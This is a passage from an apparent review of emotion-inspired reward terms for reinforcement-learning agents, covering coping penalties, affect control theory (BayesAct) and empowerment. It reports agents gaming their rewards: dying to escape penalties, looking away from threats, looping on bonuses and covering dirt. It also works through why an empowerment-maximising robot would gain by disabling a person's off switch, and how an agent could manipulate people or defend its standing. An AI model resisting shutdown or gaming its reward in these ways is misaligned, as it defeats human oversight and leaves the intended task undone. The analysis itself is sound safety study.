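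Some of the reporting is hard to reconcile. The researcher planned to analyse symptoms only in agents that solved their task at least half the time, but the results include conditions in which every agent died in every episode. The researcher also describes the standard agent as solving the world with moving obstacles, but it reached the goal there only 30 per cent of the time. These problems matter less for the two-goal world, where the standard agent always reached one of the goals.

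### Penalising high coping potential

The researcher also reversed the penalty, so that agents lost reward when coping potential was high, and called the result mania. This change caused the agents to die in most of the worlds.

| World | Death rate with no penalty | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving obstacles | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Narrow gap in lava | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.70 |
| Lava crossing | 0.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
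| Two goals | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The researcher interprets this as the opposite of anxiety, with agents drawn towards danger. The formula does reward having threats in view, but an agent that sees few also loses almost ε at every step. Like an agent with unreachable aspirations, it therefore has a reason to end the episode by any means.

Suppose that ε is 0.3 and coping potential stays near 1, so the agent loses about 0.3 per step. The lava is 2 steps away and the goal is 10 steps away. Reaching the goal earns 1, and dying earns −1. Without discounting, the agent's total reward is about 1 − 3 = −2 if it walks to the goal and −1 − 0.6 = −1.6 if it walks into the lava. It therefore gets a higher total by dying, even though it receives no reward for being in danger.

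Several of the results fit this explanation. No agents died in the two-goal world, where they could end the episode quickly and still get a reward by taking the open path to the safe goal. Corrupting the coping signal made less difference to mania than to anxiety, as we would expect if part of the effect came from the size of the penalty. And when the researcher made manic agents short-sighted, by lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, deaths fell from as much as 82 per cent to zero. The researcher argues that walking into lava takes several deliberate steps, which a short-sighted agent won't take. But a short-sighted agent also has less to escape from, because the discounted total of an endless loss of 0.3 a step is −30 at a discount factor of 0.99 and only −1.5 at 0.8.

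Both motives may have affected the agents' behaviour, since manic agents in the two-goal world seem to have kept somewhat closer to the lava without dying in it. An experiment could separate the two motives by continuing to apply the penalty after death until the time limit, so that agents could no longer avoid it by dying.

### Looking away

An agent penalised for seeing threats can avoid the penalty by not looking at them. Grid worlds of this kind make that easy because the agent's view is limited. *BabyAI* (2018) says that in the MiniGrid software the agent sees a square of 7 × 7 tiles in the direction it is facing, and cannot see through walls or closed doors. If one of four threats is ahead, turning round raises C from 0.75 to 1, although no threat has moved. Destroying the threat, if the agent can, would raise C by the same amount but usually take more effort. If the threat can move,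 turning away puts the agent in more danger because it can no longer see the threat coming.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes this problem with the example of a cleaning robot that earns reward for not seeing any mess, so it closes its eyes.

In the 2024 experiments, Prasad's group trained one agent with a penalty of 0.1 for low coping potential and a further penalty for being near the goal. When obstacles approached, the agent turned on the spot to keep them out of view, and it often got stuck in corners. The table compares its actions with those of three other agents in the same test.

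| Penalties in the reward | Left turns | Right turns | Forward steps | Episodes won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Low coping (0.01) | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Low coping (0.01), nearness to the goal | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Low coping (0.1), nearness to the goal | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.48 | 0.37 |

The last two agents differ only in the weight on coping, and the one with the larger weight turned left far more often. Looking away would produce this behaviour, but each row describes a single trained agent, and Prasad and colleagues made the comparison only after seeing the result. Turning on the spot also has other causes. In the follow-up, agents with standard learning settings and no coping penalty sometimes rotated until time ran out, because moving risked a collision. The second row suggests that a small coping penalty does no harm by itself. In a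 harder, maze-like world, that agent also won 74 per cent of its episodes, compared with 50 per cent for the standard agent.

The follow-up contains no clear evidence that agents looked away from the lava. According to its supplement, runs of three or more turns made up only about 1 per cent of the agents' behaviour at the largest penalty in the two-goal world. In the three-dimensional world, the share of forward steps fell only from 0.72 without the penalty to 0.71 with the largest one. The researcher did not record which way the agents faced, so they may still have picked routes that kept the lava behind them. Walking to the safe goal was also a better option than turning away, because it ended the penalty for good and earned a reward. The follow-up's formula implies an incentive to look away, which would be strongest where the agent can't leave.

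Other agents have raised a score based on perception without improving the world itself. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, rewarded a simulated cleaner for the number of squares that a sensor did not register as dirty. The cleaner could carry dirt to a bin or throw a rug over it. After training, it covered two of the four patches of dirt and carried none to the bin. It scored 23 out of a possible 24 or so, about the same as a cleaner that put the dirt in the bin would score.

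*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to find a character called the Oracle, several levels down in the dungeon game NetHack. It succeeded in an unprecedented 40 per cent of its attempts, but without ever leaving the first level. It had learned to kill and eat a yellow mould that causes hallucinations, which made the monsters around it keep changing their appearance. Eventually one looked like the Oracle, and the program rewarded the agent.

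Osei removed the cleaner's trick by penalising the agent for covering dirt and for ending an episode with dirt still in hand. Retrained with the help of 20 demonstrations of proper cleaning, the agent delivered two of the four patches and covered none. Looking away is harder to penalise, because an agent has to turn to get anywhere. A designer could instead compute coping potential from the positions of all known threats, for example as the share that are more than two steps away. Turning would then not raise coping potential, so the agent would have to move away from threats or, if it could, move them away.

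### Avoidance that outlasts the penalty

The follow-up tested whether deleting the coping penalty would fix agents that it had made too timid, by training the most severely affected agents further with or without the penalty.

Removing the penalty immediately reduced deaths among the manic agents to zero, compared with 53 per cent among those that kept it. The avoidant agents changed less. After further training without the penalty, they chose the risky goal in 20 per cent of cases, while those that kept the penalty never chose it. Each group had five agents, and the reported margins suggest that only one recovered.

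The likely reason is that an agent that always goes to the safe goal gets a reasonable reward every time and never enters the corridor, so it never learns that the corridor no longer carries a penalty. An extra reward for taking the risky route did not help either, because the agent never took that route and so never received the reward.

A procedure modelled on exposure therapy did work. The researcher penalised the safe route, then gradually reduced the penalty to zero. This made the agents try the corridor again, and in later tests in the original world they chose the risky goal in 93 per cent of cases. With 15 agents, that would correspond to 14 recovering. The procedure also worked on agents that had learned to avoid a tile that had once shocked them. They returned to the shorter route past it in 90 per cent of cases, compared with 20 per cent when the researcher only removed the shock.

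The problem took much longer to undo than to create. Training a healthy agent with the penalty for 150,000 steps, a quarter of the number used to train an agent from scratch, produced nearly the full effect.

An older model, described in *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* (Moutoussis, Shahar and colleagues, 2018), shows the same mechanism. A simulated animal gets a shock some seconds after a light comes on, unless it jumps over a barrier. It learns to jump as soon as the light comes on. When the shocks stop, it keeps jumping, so it rarely stays long enough to learn that the moments after the light are now safe, and they keep their bad value. When the modellers block the jump, the animal learns that no shock comes. Its fear only has to fall far enough during this treatment for it to start learning from its own experience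 again.

In that model, avoidance also fades slowly without treatment. The simulated animal sometimes jumps late, finds that the delay was harmless, and jumps a little later the next time. Real rodents kept avoiding for many trials after the shocks stopped, but had given up by about the 270th. The avoidant agents in the follow-up might have recovered in the same way with much longer training, since they also act partly at random. But a random move in a corridor lined with lava can be fatal, so their occasional visits could easily confirm the danger.

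Experiments on people and animals suggest that it matters how much they must sacrifice to avoid a threat. Vervliet and Indekeu (2015), in *Low-Cost Avoidance Behaviors are Resistant to Fear Extinction in Humans*, found that avoidance requiring little sacrifice can persist in people after the fear behind it has faded. López-Moraga, Luyten and Beckers (2024), in *A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats*, made avoidance require a realistic sacrifice and found that having had the chance to avoid made no significant difference to how the rats unlearned their fear. The agents in the two-goal world gave up 85 per cent of the available reward through avoidance, and most of them kept avoiding. Perhaps the loss had no effect because they had stopped visiting the place where they could have discovered it.

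### Bonuses that an agent can collect again

Two of the follow-up's other conditions used bonuses instead of penalties, and they show how abruptly a repeatable bonus can change an agent's behaviour. In the checking condition, the agent earned a bonus each time it returned to a checkpoint. It ignored a small bonus and went to the goal. Above a certain bonus size, it did nothing but return to the checkpoint and never completed the task. The researcher found no intermediate size that produced moderate checking.

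Suppose the goal is worth 1 and within reach, a trip back to the checkpoint takes two steps, and the discount factor is 0.99. Each trip delays the goal by two steps, which lowers its discounted value by about 0.02. If the bonus is larger than that, the agent gains by making the trip, and because nothing has changed afterwards, it gains by repeating it.

The researcher solved this by halving the bonus at every return within an episode. The bonuses are then ε, ε/2, ε/4 and so on, so their total never exceeds 2ε. The agent makes a few trips and stops when the next bonus is too small to make up for the delay. The best plans in the example are as follows.

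| First bonus | If the bonus stays the same | If the bonus halves each time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Go to the goal | Go to the goal |
| 0.1 | Never finish | Return 3 times, then finish |
| 0.2 | Never finish | Return 4 times, then finish |
| 0.4 | Never finish | Return 5 times, then finish |
| 0.6 | Never finish | Return 5 times, then finish |

The trained agents behaved in roughly this way. In the world with a narrow gap in the lava, the checking rate was 0.00, 0.16, 0.26 and 0.29 for first bonuses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, so it levelled off as the bonus grew. The researcher had tried various settings and kept a range that produced this smooth pattern, so it is not independent support for a theory of compulsion. In an earlier attempt, the researcher penalised low certainty, expecting doubtful agents to check more. They checked less, because the penalty rewarded them for being decisive,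 and decisive agents have little reason to go back.

In the addiction condition, the bonus did not shrink, and the agent could earn it repeatedly on a "drug" tile in the opposite corner from the goal. With a bonus of 0.01 or 0.02, agents spent almost no time there. With 0.05 they spent half their time on the tile, and with 0.1 about three-quarters. If the tile gives the bonus at every step, as it does in the three-dimensional version, agents switched to it only at a larger bonus than the formula would predict. An agent that collects 0.02 a step for about 70 steps earns as much as a goal worth 1, even after discounting. The agents with that bonus had probably not discovered how much reward they could collect by staying. Longer training or a better learning algorithm might lower the threshold, so a bonus that looks harmless in a short trial could become the main thing an agent pursues.

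Agents in commercial games have found similar loops. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players earn points for hitting targets along the course. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that was rewarded for its score and circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but scored on average 20 per cent more than human players. In StarCraft II, designers rewarded teams of agents for damaging enemy units, including units whose shields grow back. The agents let the shields recover and then damaged them again. Like the robot that drained its battery to recharge it, they repeated a cycle in which only one half was rewarded.

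Diminishing rewards limit what an agent can gain from such a loop. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* similarly suggests that a designer may have to cap the total reward, not just the reward per step. A cap doesn't help against looking away, as the same paper points out for the robot that closes its eyes. The coping penalty already has a limit, since the agent can do no better than a penalty of zero, which it gets as soon as the last threat is out of sight.

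## Dominance as a level to match: affect control theory

Dominance usually concerns other people, but most of the agents described so far had nobody to dominate. According to affect control theory, which the sociologist David Heise developed, people try to keep everyone's power, including their own, at the level that fits each person's role.

*Affect Control Processes* (Hoey, Schröder and Alhothali, 2013) introduces BayesAct, a program based on the theory that can handle the emotional side of a tutor or an assistant. BayesAct is the only agent in the survey by Moerland and colleagues with a control dimension alongside valence and arousal.

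### How well an event fits its roles

Affect control theory gives every identity and action a position on three scales: evaluation (bad to good), potency (weak to powerful) and activity (calm to lively). The scales run from −4.3 to 4.3, and researchers find the positions by asking people to rate words. English speakers put a professor at 1.7, 1.8 and 0.5, and a student at 1.8, 0.7 and 1.2. They therefore see the two as about equally nice, but the professor as more powerful and less active. Potency corresponds to dominance, and Hoey and colleagues also link it to coping potential.

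Events change these impressions. A professor who yells at a student seems much less nice than professors usually do, a little less powerful and more agitated. Researchers have estimated equations for such shifts from people's ratings of a few hundred described events. The theory then measures how far an event has moved the impressions from their usual positions:

deflection = Σ wᵢ(fᵢ − τᵢ)²

Here f is a usual rating, τ is the impression after the event, and w is a weight, normally 1. The sum has nine terms, three each for the person acting, the action and the person acted on.

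The table works through three events. The usual ratings are real, but the impressions after each event are invented. The sums leave out the three numbers for the action.

| Event | Impression of the professor | Impression of the student | Deflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (usual ratings) | 1.7, 1.8, 0.5 | 1.8, 0.7, 1.2 | 0 |
| Professor advises student | 1.6, 1.9, 0.3 | 1.7, 0.6, 1.0 | 0.12 |
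| Professor yells at student | −0.3, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.2, −0.3, 0.7 | 6.70 |
| Student orders professor about | 1.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.8, 2.2, 1.9 | 6.12 |

In the last row, the student's potency rises by 1.5 and the professor's falls by 1.5. Each change adds 1.5² = 2.25 to the deflection, so the student's gain in power counts as an error as large as the professor's loss. According to the theory, people find deflection unpleasant and act to reduce it. For example, the student might apologise, which would bring both back towards their usual potency.

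Hoey and colleagues cite studies in which people were less likely to do things that would cause high deflection. The theory also accounted for how mock leaders spoke in a simulated business game.

People can also reduce deflection by changing their minds about who somebody is. *Conservatives Overfit, Liberals Underfit* (Hoey and MacKinnon, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who harasses a patient. Observers can try to stop the doctor, or they can stop thinking of this person as a doctor. The identity that best fits the behaviour has an evaluation of −4.3, the lowest possible, compared with 2.7 for a doctor.

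### A program that keeps to its role

BayesAct adds deflection to the reward as a penalty:

r = task reward − w × deflection

Hoey and colleagues leave open which weight w is best. Moerland and colleagues list BayesAct among agents that include emotion in their description of the state. That is also correct, since the program tracks how good, powerful and active both parties seem.

The program cannot observe a person's identity directly, so it keeps many estimates of it and updates them as the person speaks and acts. It chooses what to do separately from how to do it. A tutor can set the same exercise as a command, rated −0.1, 1.3 and 1.6, or as a suggestion, rated 1.8, 1.4 and 0.8. The program generates several deliveries that would suit the relationship and picks the one with the highest expected reward at the next step.

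In one set of simulations, two copies of the program with randomly chosen identities interacted for 50 turns. Each usually had a good estimate of the other's identity within about 15 turns. This worked even with enough noise to turn "apprehend" into "confide in". However, both copies followed the theory exactly, which people may not do.

Hoey's group also ran a pilot study with 20 people, who practised questions from a US graduate admissions test for an average of 20 minutes. After each question they could click on a remark, such as a complaint that the question was too hard, and the tutor replied. Ten people used BayesAct, and ten used a tutor that picked its replies at random from the same list. Mean deflection was 2.9 with BayesAct and 4.5 with the random tutor. The BayesAct group rated their tutor significantly better on six of ten survey questions, including whether the dialogue was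 simple and natural. The groups did not differ significantly in how much they enjoyed the sessions.

The random tutor was easy to beat because its list included "I wonder if you are just too stupid for this". A tutor that always encouraged the student would have been a harder test. The study also did not measure whether anyone learned more.

The other application was an assistant that helps people with dementia wash their hands. An existing version plays recorded prompts always in the same tone. Hoey and colleagues simulated people who saw themselves in different ways and compared BayesAct with three fixed tones. The table gives the average number of turns a simulated person took. Trials stopped after about 50 turns even if the person had not finished.

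| Person's identity (potency) | BayesAct | Always "prompt" | Always "confer with" | Always "command" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient (−0.69) | 13.0 | 12.9 | 12.6 | 30.1 |
| Elder (0.01) | 12.8 | 16.9 | 12.6 | 41.5 |
| Convalescent (0.09) | 13.3 | 19.0 | 13.9 | 31.6 |
| Boss (2.16) | 25.0 | 50.6 | 32.1 | 50.6 |

Commands worked badly with everyone. In one run, an elder who had stopped partway kept receiving the same order. Deflection rose from about 1.6 to 7, and the elder took another 48 steps to finish. A consultative tone did about as well as BayesAct with everyone except the boss, so adapting to the person mattered mainly for the most powerful identity.

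The result is partly built into the simulation. Hoey and colleagues programmed the simulated people to make less progress when deflection was high, so a program that keeps deflection low was very likely to help them. The experiment does show that BayesAct can find a suitable tone without being told who it is dealing with. Only a trial with real people could show whether the tone affects how well they wash their hands.

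### Rewarding the level, a set point or the change

Suppose a program gives an agent a dominance score D between 0 and 1. D is now 0.5, and the agent can raise it to 0.9 in one step and keep it there. A designer could reward the level of D, penalise its squared distance from a set point of 0.5, or use D as a potential and reward only its discounted change. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total rewards are as follows.

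| Reward at each step | Keep D at 0.5 | Raise D to 0.9 | Gain from raising D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level: D | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| Set point: −(D − 0.5)² | 0 | −1.6 | −1.6 |
| Discounted change: 0.9 × new D − old D | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

If the designer rewards the level, the agent receives 0.4 more at every step, or 4 in total, so it would give up as much as 4 in discounted task reward to become more dominant. With the set point, the extra dominance lowers the reward by 0.4² = 0.16 a step, or 1.6 in total, so the agent would give up some task reward to avoid it.

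With the discounted change, the agent earns 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.31 for raising D from 0.5 to 0.9, then loses 0.09 at every step it stays at 0.9. An agent that stays at 0.5 loses 0.05 at every step. Both plans have a discounted total of −0.5, so the best policy raises dominance only if the task calls for it.

BayesAct uses a set point for potency, so how far it limits the agent's pursuit of power depends on the target the designer chooses. If the target were 0.9, an agent at 0.5 would gain 1.6 by raising its dominance to 0.9. It would then have no reason to go further, whereas an agent rewarded for its level of dominance would.

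An agent with a set point for dominance has a reason to defend what it has, like the robot that guards its charger. If somebody lowers D from 0.5 to 0.1, an agent with a target of 0.5 loses 0.16 reward per step until D recovers. The formula squares the distance, so this penalty is 16 times the penalty for a drop of 0.1, and the agent would tolerate small slights but resist a large loss of standing.

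Unlike this simple set point, deflection also includes the other person. An agent that rewards itself for dominance relative to others could gain by making the people around it weaker. A BayesAct tutor loses reward when a student seems weaker than students usually do, even if the tutor's own potency is exactly right.

### Dominance scores in later systems

Several later systems compute potency or dominance without rewarding the agent for having more of it. *EmoACT* (2025) uses affect control theory to decide which emotion an artificial agent should display, based on the gap between its identity and the impression it has made. *Sentipolis* (2026) describes simulated characters run by language models that carry pleasure, arousal and dominance scores from one encounter to the next. These scores affect the characters' memories and later actions.

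In *Socio-Affective Agents as Models of Human Behaviour in the Networked Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017), BayesAct agents choose whether to cooperate with their neighbours. Deflection determines which actions an agent is most likely to examine, but the agent then chooses the one with the highest reward. An agent that models itself and its neighbour as friends examines friendly actions first, which are closer to cooperation, but it can still defect if defecting has a higher reward.

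*EEmo-Logic* (2026) does include dominance in a reward, which is used to train a model to assess the emotions that images evoke. The model is rewarded for predicting valence, arousal and dominance accurately, so the reward doesn't favor high dominance over low. *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026), the study in which agents gave up the better goal to avoid lava, comes closer to rewarding dominance by penalizing low coping potential.

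Hoey and MacKinnon also point to related work by Natasha Jaques and colleagues, who added social influence to what their agents try to maximise. Hoey and MacKinnon regard influence as a signal of power. The added reward encourages something close to what the word "dominance" suggests, though it does not come from a model of emotion.

The effect of rewarding an agent's level of dominance would depend on how the program measures it. In *An Explainable Emotion Alignment Framework for LLM-Empowered Agent in Metaverse Service Ecosystem* (2025), simulated delivery riders have positive dominance at the top of the income list and negative dominance at the bottom. The score describes the riders' emotional state, but if a designer also used it as a reward, a rider could gain by delivering more or by making the others deliver less. Riders could not all succeed, because one can move up the list only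 if another moves down.

### What matching a role would favour

The BayesAct experiments were too short and simple to show what an agent would do under strong pressure to reduce deflection, but we can work out some of its behavior from the formula.

An agent with a powerful identity would try to keep its standing. Suppose a designer gives an agent the identity of a boss, with a potency of 2.16, and its colleagues treat it as an equal, so that the potency of its impression falls to 0.5. The gap adds 1.66² = 2.76 to the deflection at every step, and the agent can reduce the deflection by giving orders or refusing requests. An agent with the identity of an assistant, rated 0.51, would have almost no such incentive. The same reward formula can therefore produce a deferential agent or a domineering one, depending on the potency rating of its identity.

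This concern for standing does not by itself give the agent a reason to stay switched on, because deflection is only ever a penalty. An assistant that could hang up may even gain by doing so when its identity clashes with the user's. In one of the simulations, the two identities were close to "lady" and "shoplifter", and deflection was high even when both were known from the start.

An agent in a junior role has the opposite problem and may defer when it should object. Suppose an assistant sees that its boss is about to make a mistake, and contradicting the boss would raise deflection by 3. If deflection has a weight of 1, the assistant speaks up only if that raises the task reward by more than 3. If the designer left the mistake out of the task reward, the assistant will say nothing.

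Uncertainty could make this worse. Hoey and MacKinnon's revised agents rely more on social expectations when a situation is hard to predict. The two researchers see this as a strength because it should help agents cooperate, and they cite experiments in which people cared more about fairness when they were uncertain. But a confusing emergency is also hard to predict, and a junior colleague's objection may be especially valuable in one. A designer could give the agent an identity that people expect to object, such as an inspector, but the agent might then find fault where there is none.

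An agent could also reduce deflection without improving its situation. Hoey and colleagues mention that a program might be able to set its own identity. If it could, an assistant that users bullied might come to see itself as someone people bully, and the deflection would shrink while the bullying continued.

The task reward could also encourage manipulation. Hoey and colleagues expect that an agent with more time to plan could find actions that increase its reward by departing from the norm too slightly for anyone to notice. They say this would make it possible to build effective manipulative agents, which they leave to future work. The version of BayesAct they tested looked only one step ahead, so it had little opportunity to find such plans.

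The formula depends on whose ratings the designer uses. Hoey and MacKinnon use ratings from a 2015 survey of 1,742 people in the United States. The earlier simulations combined ratings collected in Indiana in 2004–05 with American equations from 1978. Hoey and colleagues report that people within a culture mostly agree in their ratings, that the averages stay stable for long periods, and that separate equations exist for Japanese and German. A designer can therefore adapt the agent to another culture, but the agent will still treat that culture's usual ranking of people as correct.

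Hoey and MacKinnon give an example of how this could go wrong. An agent sees a woman in a white coat in a hospital and, perhaps because of a gender stereotype, assigns a 70 per cent probability to her being a nurse and 30 per cent to her being a doctor. Nurses have an average potency of 1.9 and doctors 2.95. If she then acts with authority, the agent becomes more confident that she is a doctor. If the agent knows she is a nurse, her authority counts as deflection, and the agent has a reason to steer her back towards 1.9. But the people surveyed disagreed more about the potency of nurses than of doctors, with a variance of 2.5 against 1.4, so many of them would not have found her authority unusual.

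## Empowerment: rewarding an agent for the options it controls

A BayesAct agent treats too much power as an error, because its formula compares the agent's potency with a target. An agent can instead earn reward for everything it can bring about. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced the best-known measure of this, empowerment, in 2005. It is the maximum information that an agent's actions can carry about its later states.

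Empowerment comes from information theory, the mathematics of communication, not from a model of emotion. It is only one way to interpret "control", though it has some support in psychology. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) relates it to Martin Seligman's work on learned helplessness in people whose actions seem to have random effects or none. It also cites studies in which people doing a control task associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when their empowerment was high.

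A designer who wants a sense-of-control term could therefore reasonably choose empowerment, but the agent would behave very differently from the ones described so far. For example, the predator walled into a corner would eventually score close to 1 for control under the familiarity formula, but its empowerment is zero.

### Counting outcomes in bits

The formula is

empowerment = max I(A; S′), where I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

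A is the agent's action and S′ is the state it senses afterwards. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit. The first term is high when many different states can follow. The second subtracts the uncertainty that remains once we know the action, so outcomes that happen by chance don't count. The maximum is over all the probabilities the agent could assign to its actions.

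Suppose a robot on a grid can move north, south, east or west, or stay put, and the results of its actions are never random. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, show that in such a world empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach and tell apart. On open floor the robot can reach five cells in one step, which gives log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. In a dead end it can only stay or go back, which gives log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If the robot is switched off, its actions have no effect, so its empowerment is 0 bits.

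Many possible outcomes give an agent no empowerment unless its actions affect which one occurs. If the floor is so slippery that every action sends the robot to one of the five cells at random, H(S′) is still 2.32 bits, but so is H(S′ | A), and empowerment is zero. For the same reason, an agent rewarded for empowerment has no incentive to watch television static. A remote control that produces a random picture adds at most one bit, for the choice between pressing and not pressing.

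The formula also measures what the agent could do rather than its actual behavior. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives the example of an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. If the agent picks each action equally often, its choice gives only 0.08 bits of information about the outcome. Its empowerment is still 1 bit, because it could choose the last action half the time.

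Longer plans are harder to evaluate. An agent that chooses among five actions at each step has 3,125 possible five-step sequences and almost 10 million ten-step sequences. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) notes that programs usually have to approximate true empowerment.

### The price of an off switch

Suppose a person switches the robot off with probability 0.5 before its next move takes effect, whatever move it chooses. The robot's choice then decides which of five cells it reaches only half the time, so its empowerment falls from 2.32 bits to 0.5 × 2.32 = 1.16 bits. If the robot can disable the switch, doing so raises its empowerment back to 2.32 bits, a gain of 1.16 bits, even though nobody has given it a task.

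That is the gain for a single step. If the robot receives its empowerment as reward at every step, with a discount factor of 0.9, the gain is much larger, because a robot that has been switched off receives no further reward.

| Chance of being switched off at each step | Empowerment now (bits) | Discounted total (bits) | Gain from disabling the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.32 | 23.2 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 2.30 | 21.1 | 2.1 |
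| 0.5 | 1.16 | 2.1 | 21.1 |

Even a switch that a person uses once in a hundred steps is worth disabling if that costs the robot less than 2.1 bits.

The example assumes that the robot knows the switch exists, knows roughly how often the person uses it, and can disable it. It also assumes that being switched off looks the same whichever action the robot had chosen. If the robot completed its move first and its position still counted as the outcome, the switch would not reduce its empowerment in the first step.

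It matters most that the person ignores what the robot does. If the person pressed the switch only when the robot entered one particular cell, "off" would replace that cell as one of five outcomes, and one-step empowerment would stay at 2.32 bits. The robot would lose empowerment only over longer plans, because it could do nothing after entering the cell. A switch that only the robot can press would add a sixth outcome and raise its empowerment to 2.58 bits. The formula therefore rewards an agent for having an off switch it controls and penalises it for leaving one under somebody else's control.

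The researchers who developed empowerment saw this early and did not regard it as a fault. They wanted to explain why animals keep themselves alive and prepared even when they have no particular goal. Salge and colleagues equate zero empowerment with death, and write that maximising empowerment gives an agent "a natural drive for death aversion". That drive is sensible in an animal, but it is a safety problem in a machine that people may need to stop.

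### Mazes, boxes and other agents

In the first demonstration, Klyubin's group computed the empowerment of every square in a 10 × 10 maze for plans of five steps. Salge and colleagues report that the values ran from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, corresponding to 11 to 46 reachable squares. The squares with the highest empowerment also tended to be close to the rest of the maze on average, although the calculation covered only five steps. An agent that follows this measure would leave dead ends for junctions and then have no reason to go anywhere else. The reward would therefore discourage it from fetching something from a dead end, even if the designer wanted it to.

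A second set of maps showed how much empowerment depends on what the agent can sense. Klyubin's group put a box in the middle of an open grid and varied whether the agent could push the box and whether it could perceive it.

| | Agent perceives the box | Agent does not perceive the box |
|---|---|---|
| Agent can push the box | Empowerment is highest near the box | Empowerment is the same everywhere |
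| Agent cannot push the box | Empowerment is lowest near the box | Empowerment is lowest near the box |

An agent that can move a box but not perceive it gains no empowerment from being near it. A designer can therefore limit the kinds of power an agent pursues by choosing what counts as the outcome. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) includes this choice in the formula as a "sensor" that selects which parts of the future state the agent seeks to control. A robot whose sensor covers only its own position has no direct reason to control people's bank accounts. But no choice of sensor removes the incentive to stay switched on, because a robot that is off can't control anything its sensor covers.

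Looking further ahead does not remove the robot's incentive to avoid being switched off either. If the robot plans 100 steps ahead in the maze, it can reach all 100 squares from anywhere, so every square is worth log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because an agent that can do everything has no reason to prefer one place to another. But the incentive to avoid being switched off is stronger, since the robot would lose 6.64 bits instead of 2.32.

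When several agents share a world, one agent may gain options by reducing another's. Philippe Capdepuy studied such cases, and Salge and colleagues summarise the results. In some worlds one agent could raise its empowerment only by lowering another's, while in others selfish agents all ended up with high empowerment. In one simulation, agents could sense only how many others were nearby in each direction. An agent on its own sensed nothing, whatever it did, and an agent in a dense crowd couldn't move. Populations evolved to maximise their individual empowerment formed structured groups that balanced having others to sense with having room to move.

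### Learning empowerment from experience

In these small worlds the program knew the rules and could count outcomes, but an agent that sees only images has to estimate its empowerment. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) replaced the exact calculation with a lower bound that neural networks can learn, which let the program go directly from pixels to actions. The method worked on the small problems used to test it, but those results are weak evidence of how such an agent would behave in a complicated world.

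Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, explains a simple version of the bound. The agent trains a second network, q, to guess which action it took from the states before and after. Its reward for a step is

r = log q(a | s, s′) − log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the agent chooses action a in state s. The reward is high when the action was hard to predict and is easy to recognise from its result.

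If the robot picks its five actions evenly on open floor, each has a probability of 0.2. The result shows exactly which action it took, so the reward is log₂ 1 − log₂ 0.2 = 2.32 bits, the same as its true empowerment. In the dead end, four of the five actions leave it where it is. Going back still earns 2.32 bits. After any of the other four, the network can only assign a probability of 0.25 to the action taken, so the robot earns log₂ 0.25 − log₂ 0.2 = 0.32 bits. The average is 0.72 bits, which is less than the true value of 1 because picking evenly is not the best mix of actions here.

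The learned bound changes the incentive slightly. It rewards the robot only for varying its actions in ways that have recognisable effects, whereas the exact formula rewards it for being where it has options, even if it never uses them. Belikov points out that an agent can exploit the bound when its actions are continuous, such as how hard to push. Larger movements are easier to tell apart, so the agent can raise its reward by making ever bigger ones unless the designer limits their size.

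### Stuck on a dial

Empowerment solves the noisy-television problem but has a similar problem of its own. Belikov argues that an agent may fixate on an object that is easy to control and has many states, such as a switch with many settings, and compares this to people hooked on computer games.

Suppose a dial in the corner has 100 settings, and the cleaning robot can turn it to any of them in one step. Next to the dial, the robot has at least 6.64 bits of empowerment, compared with 2.32 elsewhere on the floor. If cleaning earns 1 a step and each bit of empowerment earns w, the robot gives up 4.32w at every step it spends cleaning. With w above about 0.23, its best policy is to stay at the dial forever, standing still if the reward uses the exact formula and turning the dial repeatedly if it uses the learned bound.

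This is reward hacking without any attempt to gain power in the usual sense, since the dial may be connected to nothing. Belikov gives two more examples. A robot can earn reward by filling a notebook with random symbols, because the page afterwards shows exactly what it did. Two agents can also earn reward from each other's replies to their messages. If each replies predictably, a choice among 26 letters is worth 4.70 bits to the sender, even if the conversation means nothing.

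Belikov thinks that changing the agent's reward alone probably cannot solve the problem, and suggests changing the environment too. Each action could use energy, and an agent that ran low would lose precise control of its movements, which would reduce its empowerment. It would therefore have to leave the dial occasionally to recharge. Other agents could also disturb its hiding place or compete for it. Belikov proposes experiments to test such limits but has not reported results. If the limits work, they would create a new problem, because the agent would have a reason to secure its energy supply, like the robot that guards its charger. Belikov also expects that competition may lead agents to defend the places where they have the most control.

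### Power as a goal in itself

An agent may seek power as a means to other goals. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that power-seeking can also result directly from how an agent is motivated. In their example, an agent chooses between two regions that offer the same short-term reward, but one gives it more control. An agent that maximises empowerment prefers that region, while one interested only in the short-term reward may be indifferent.

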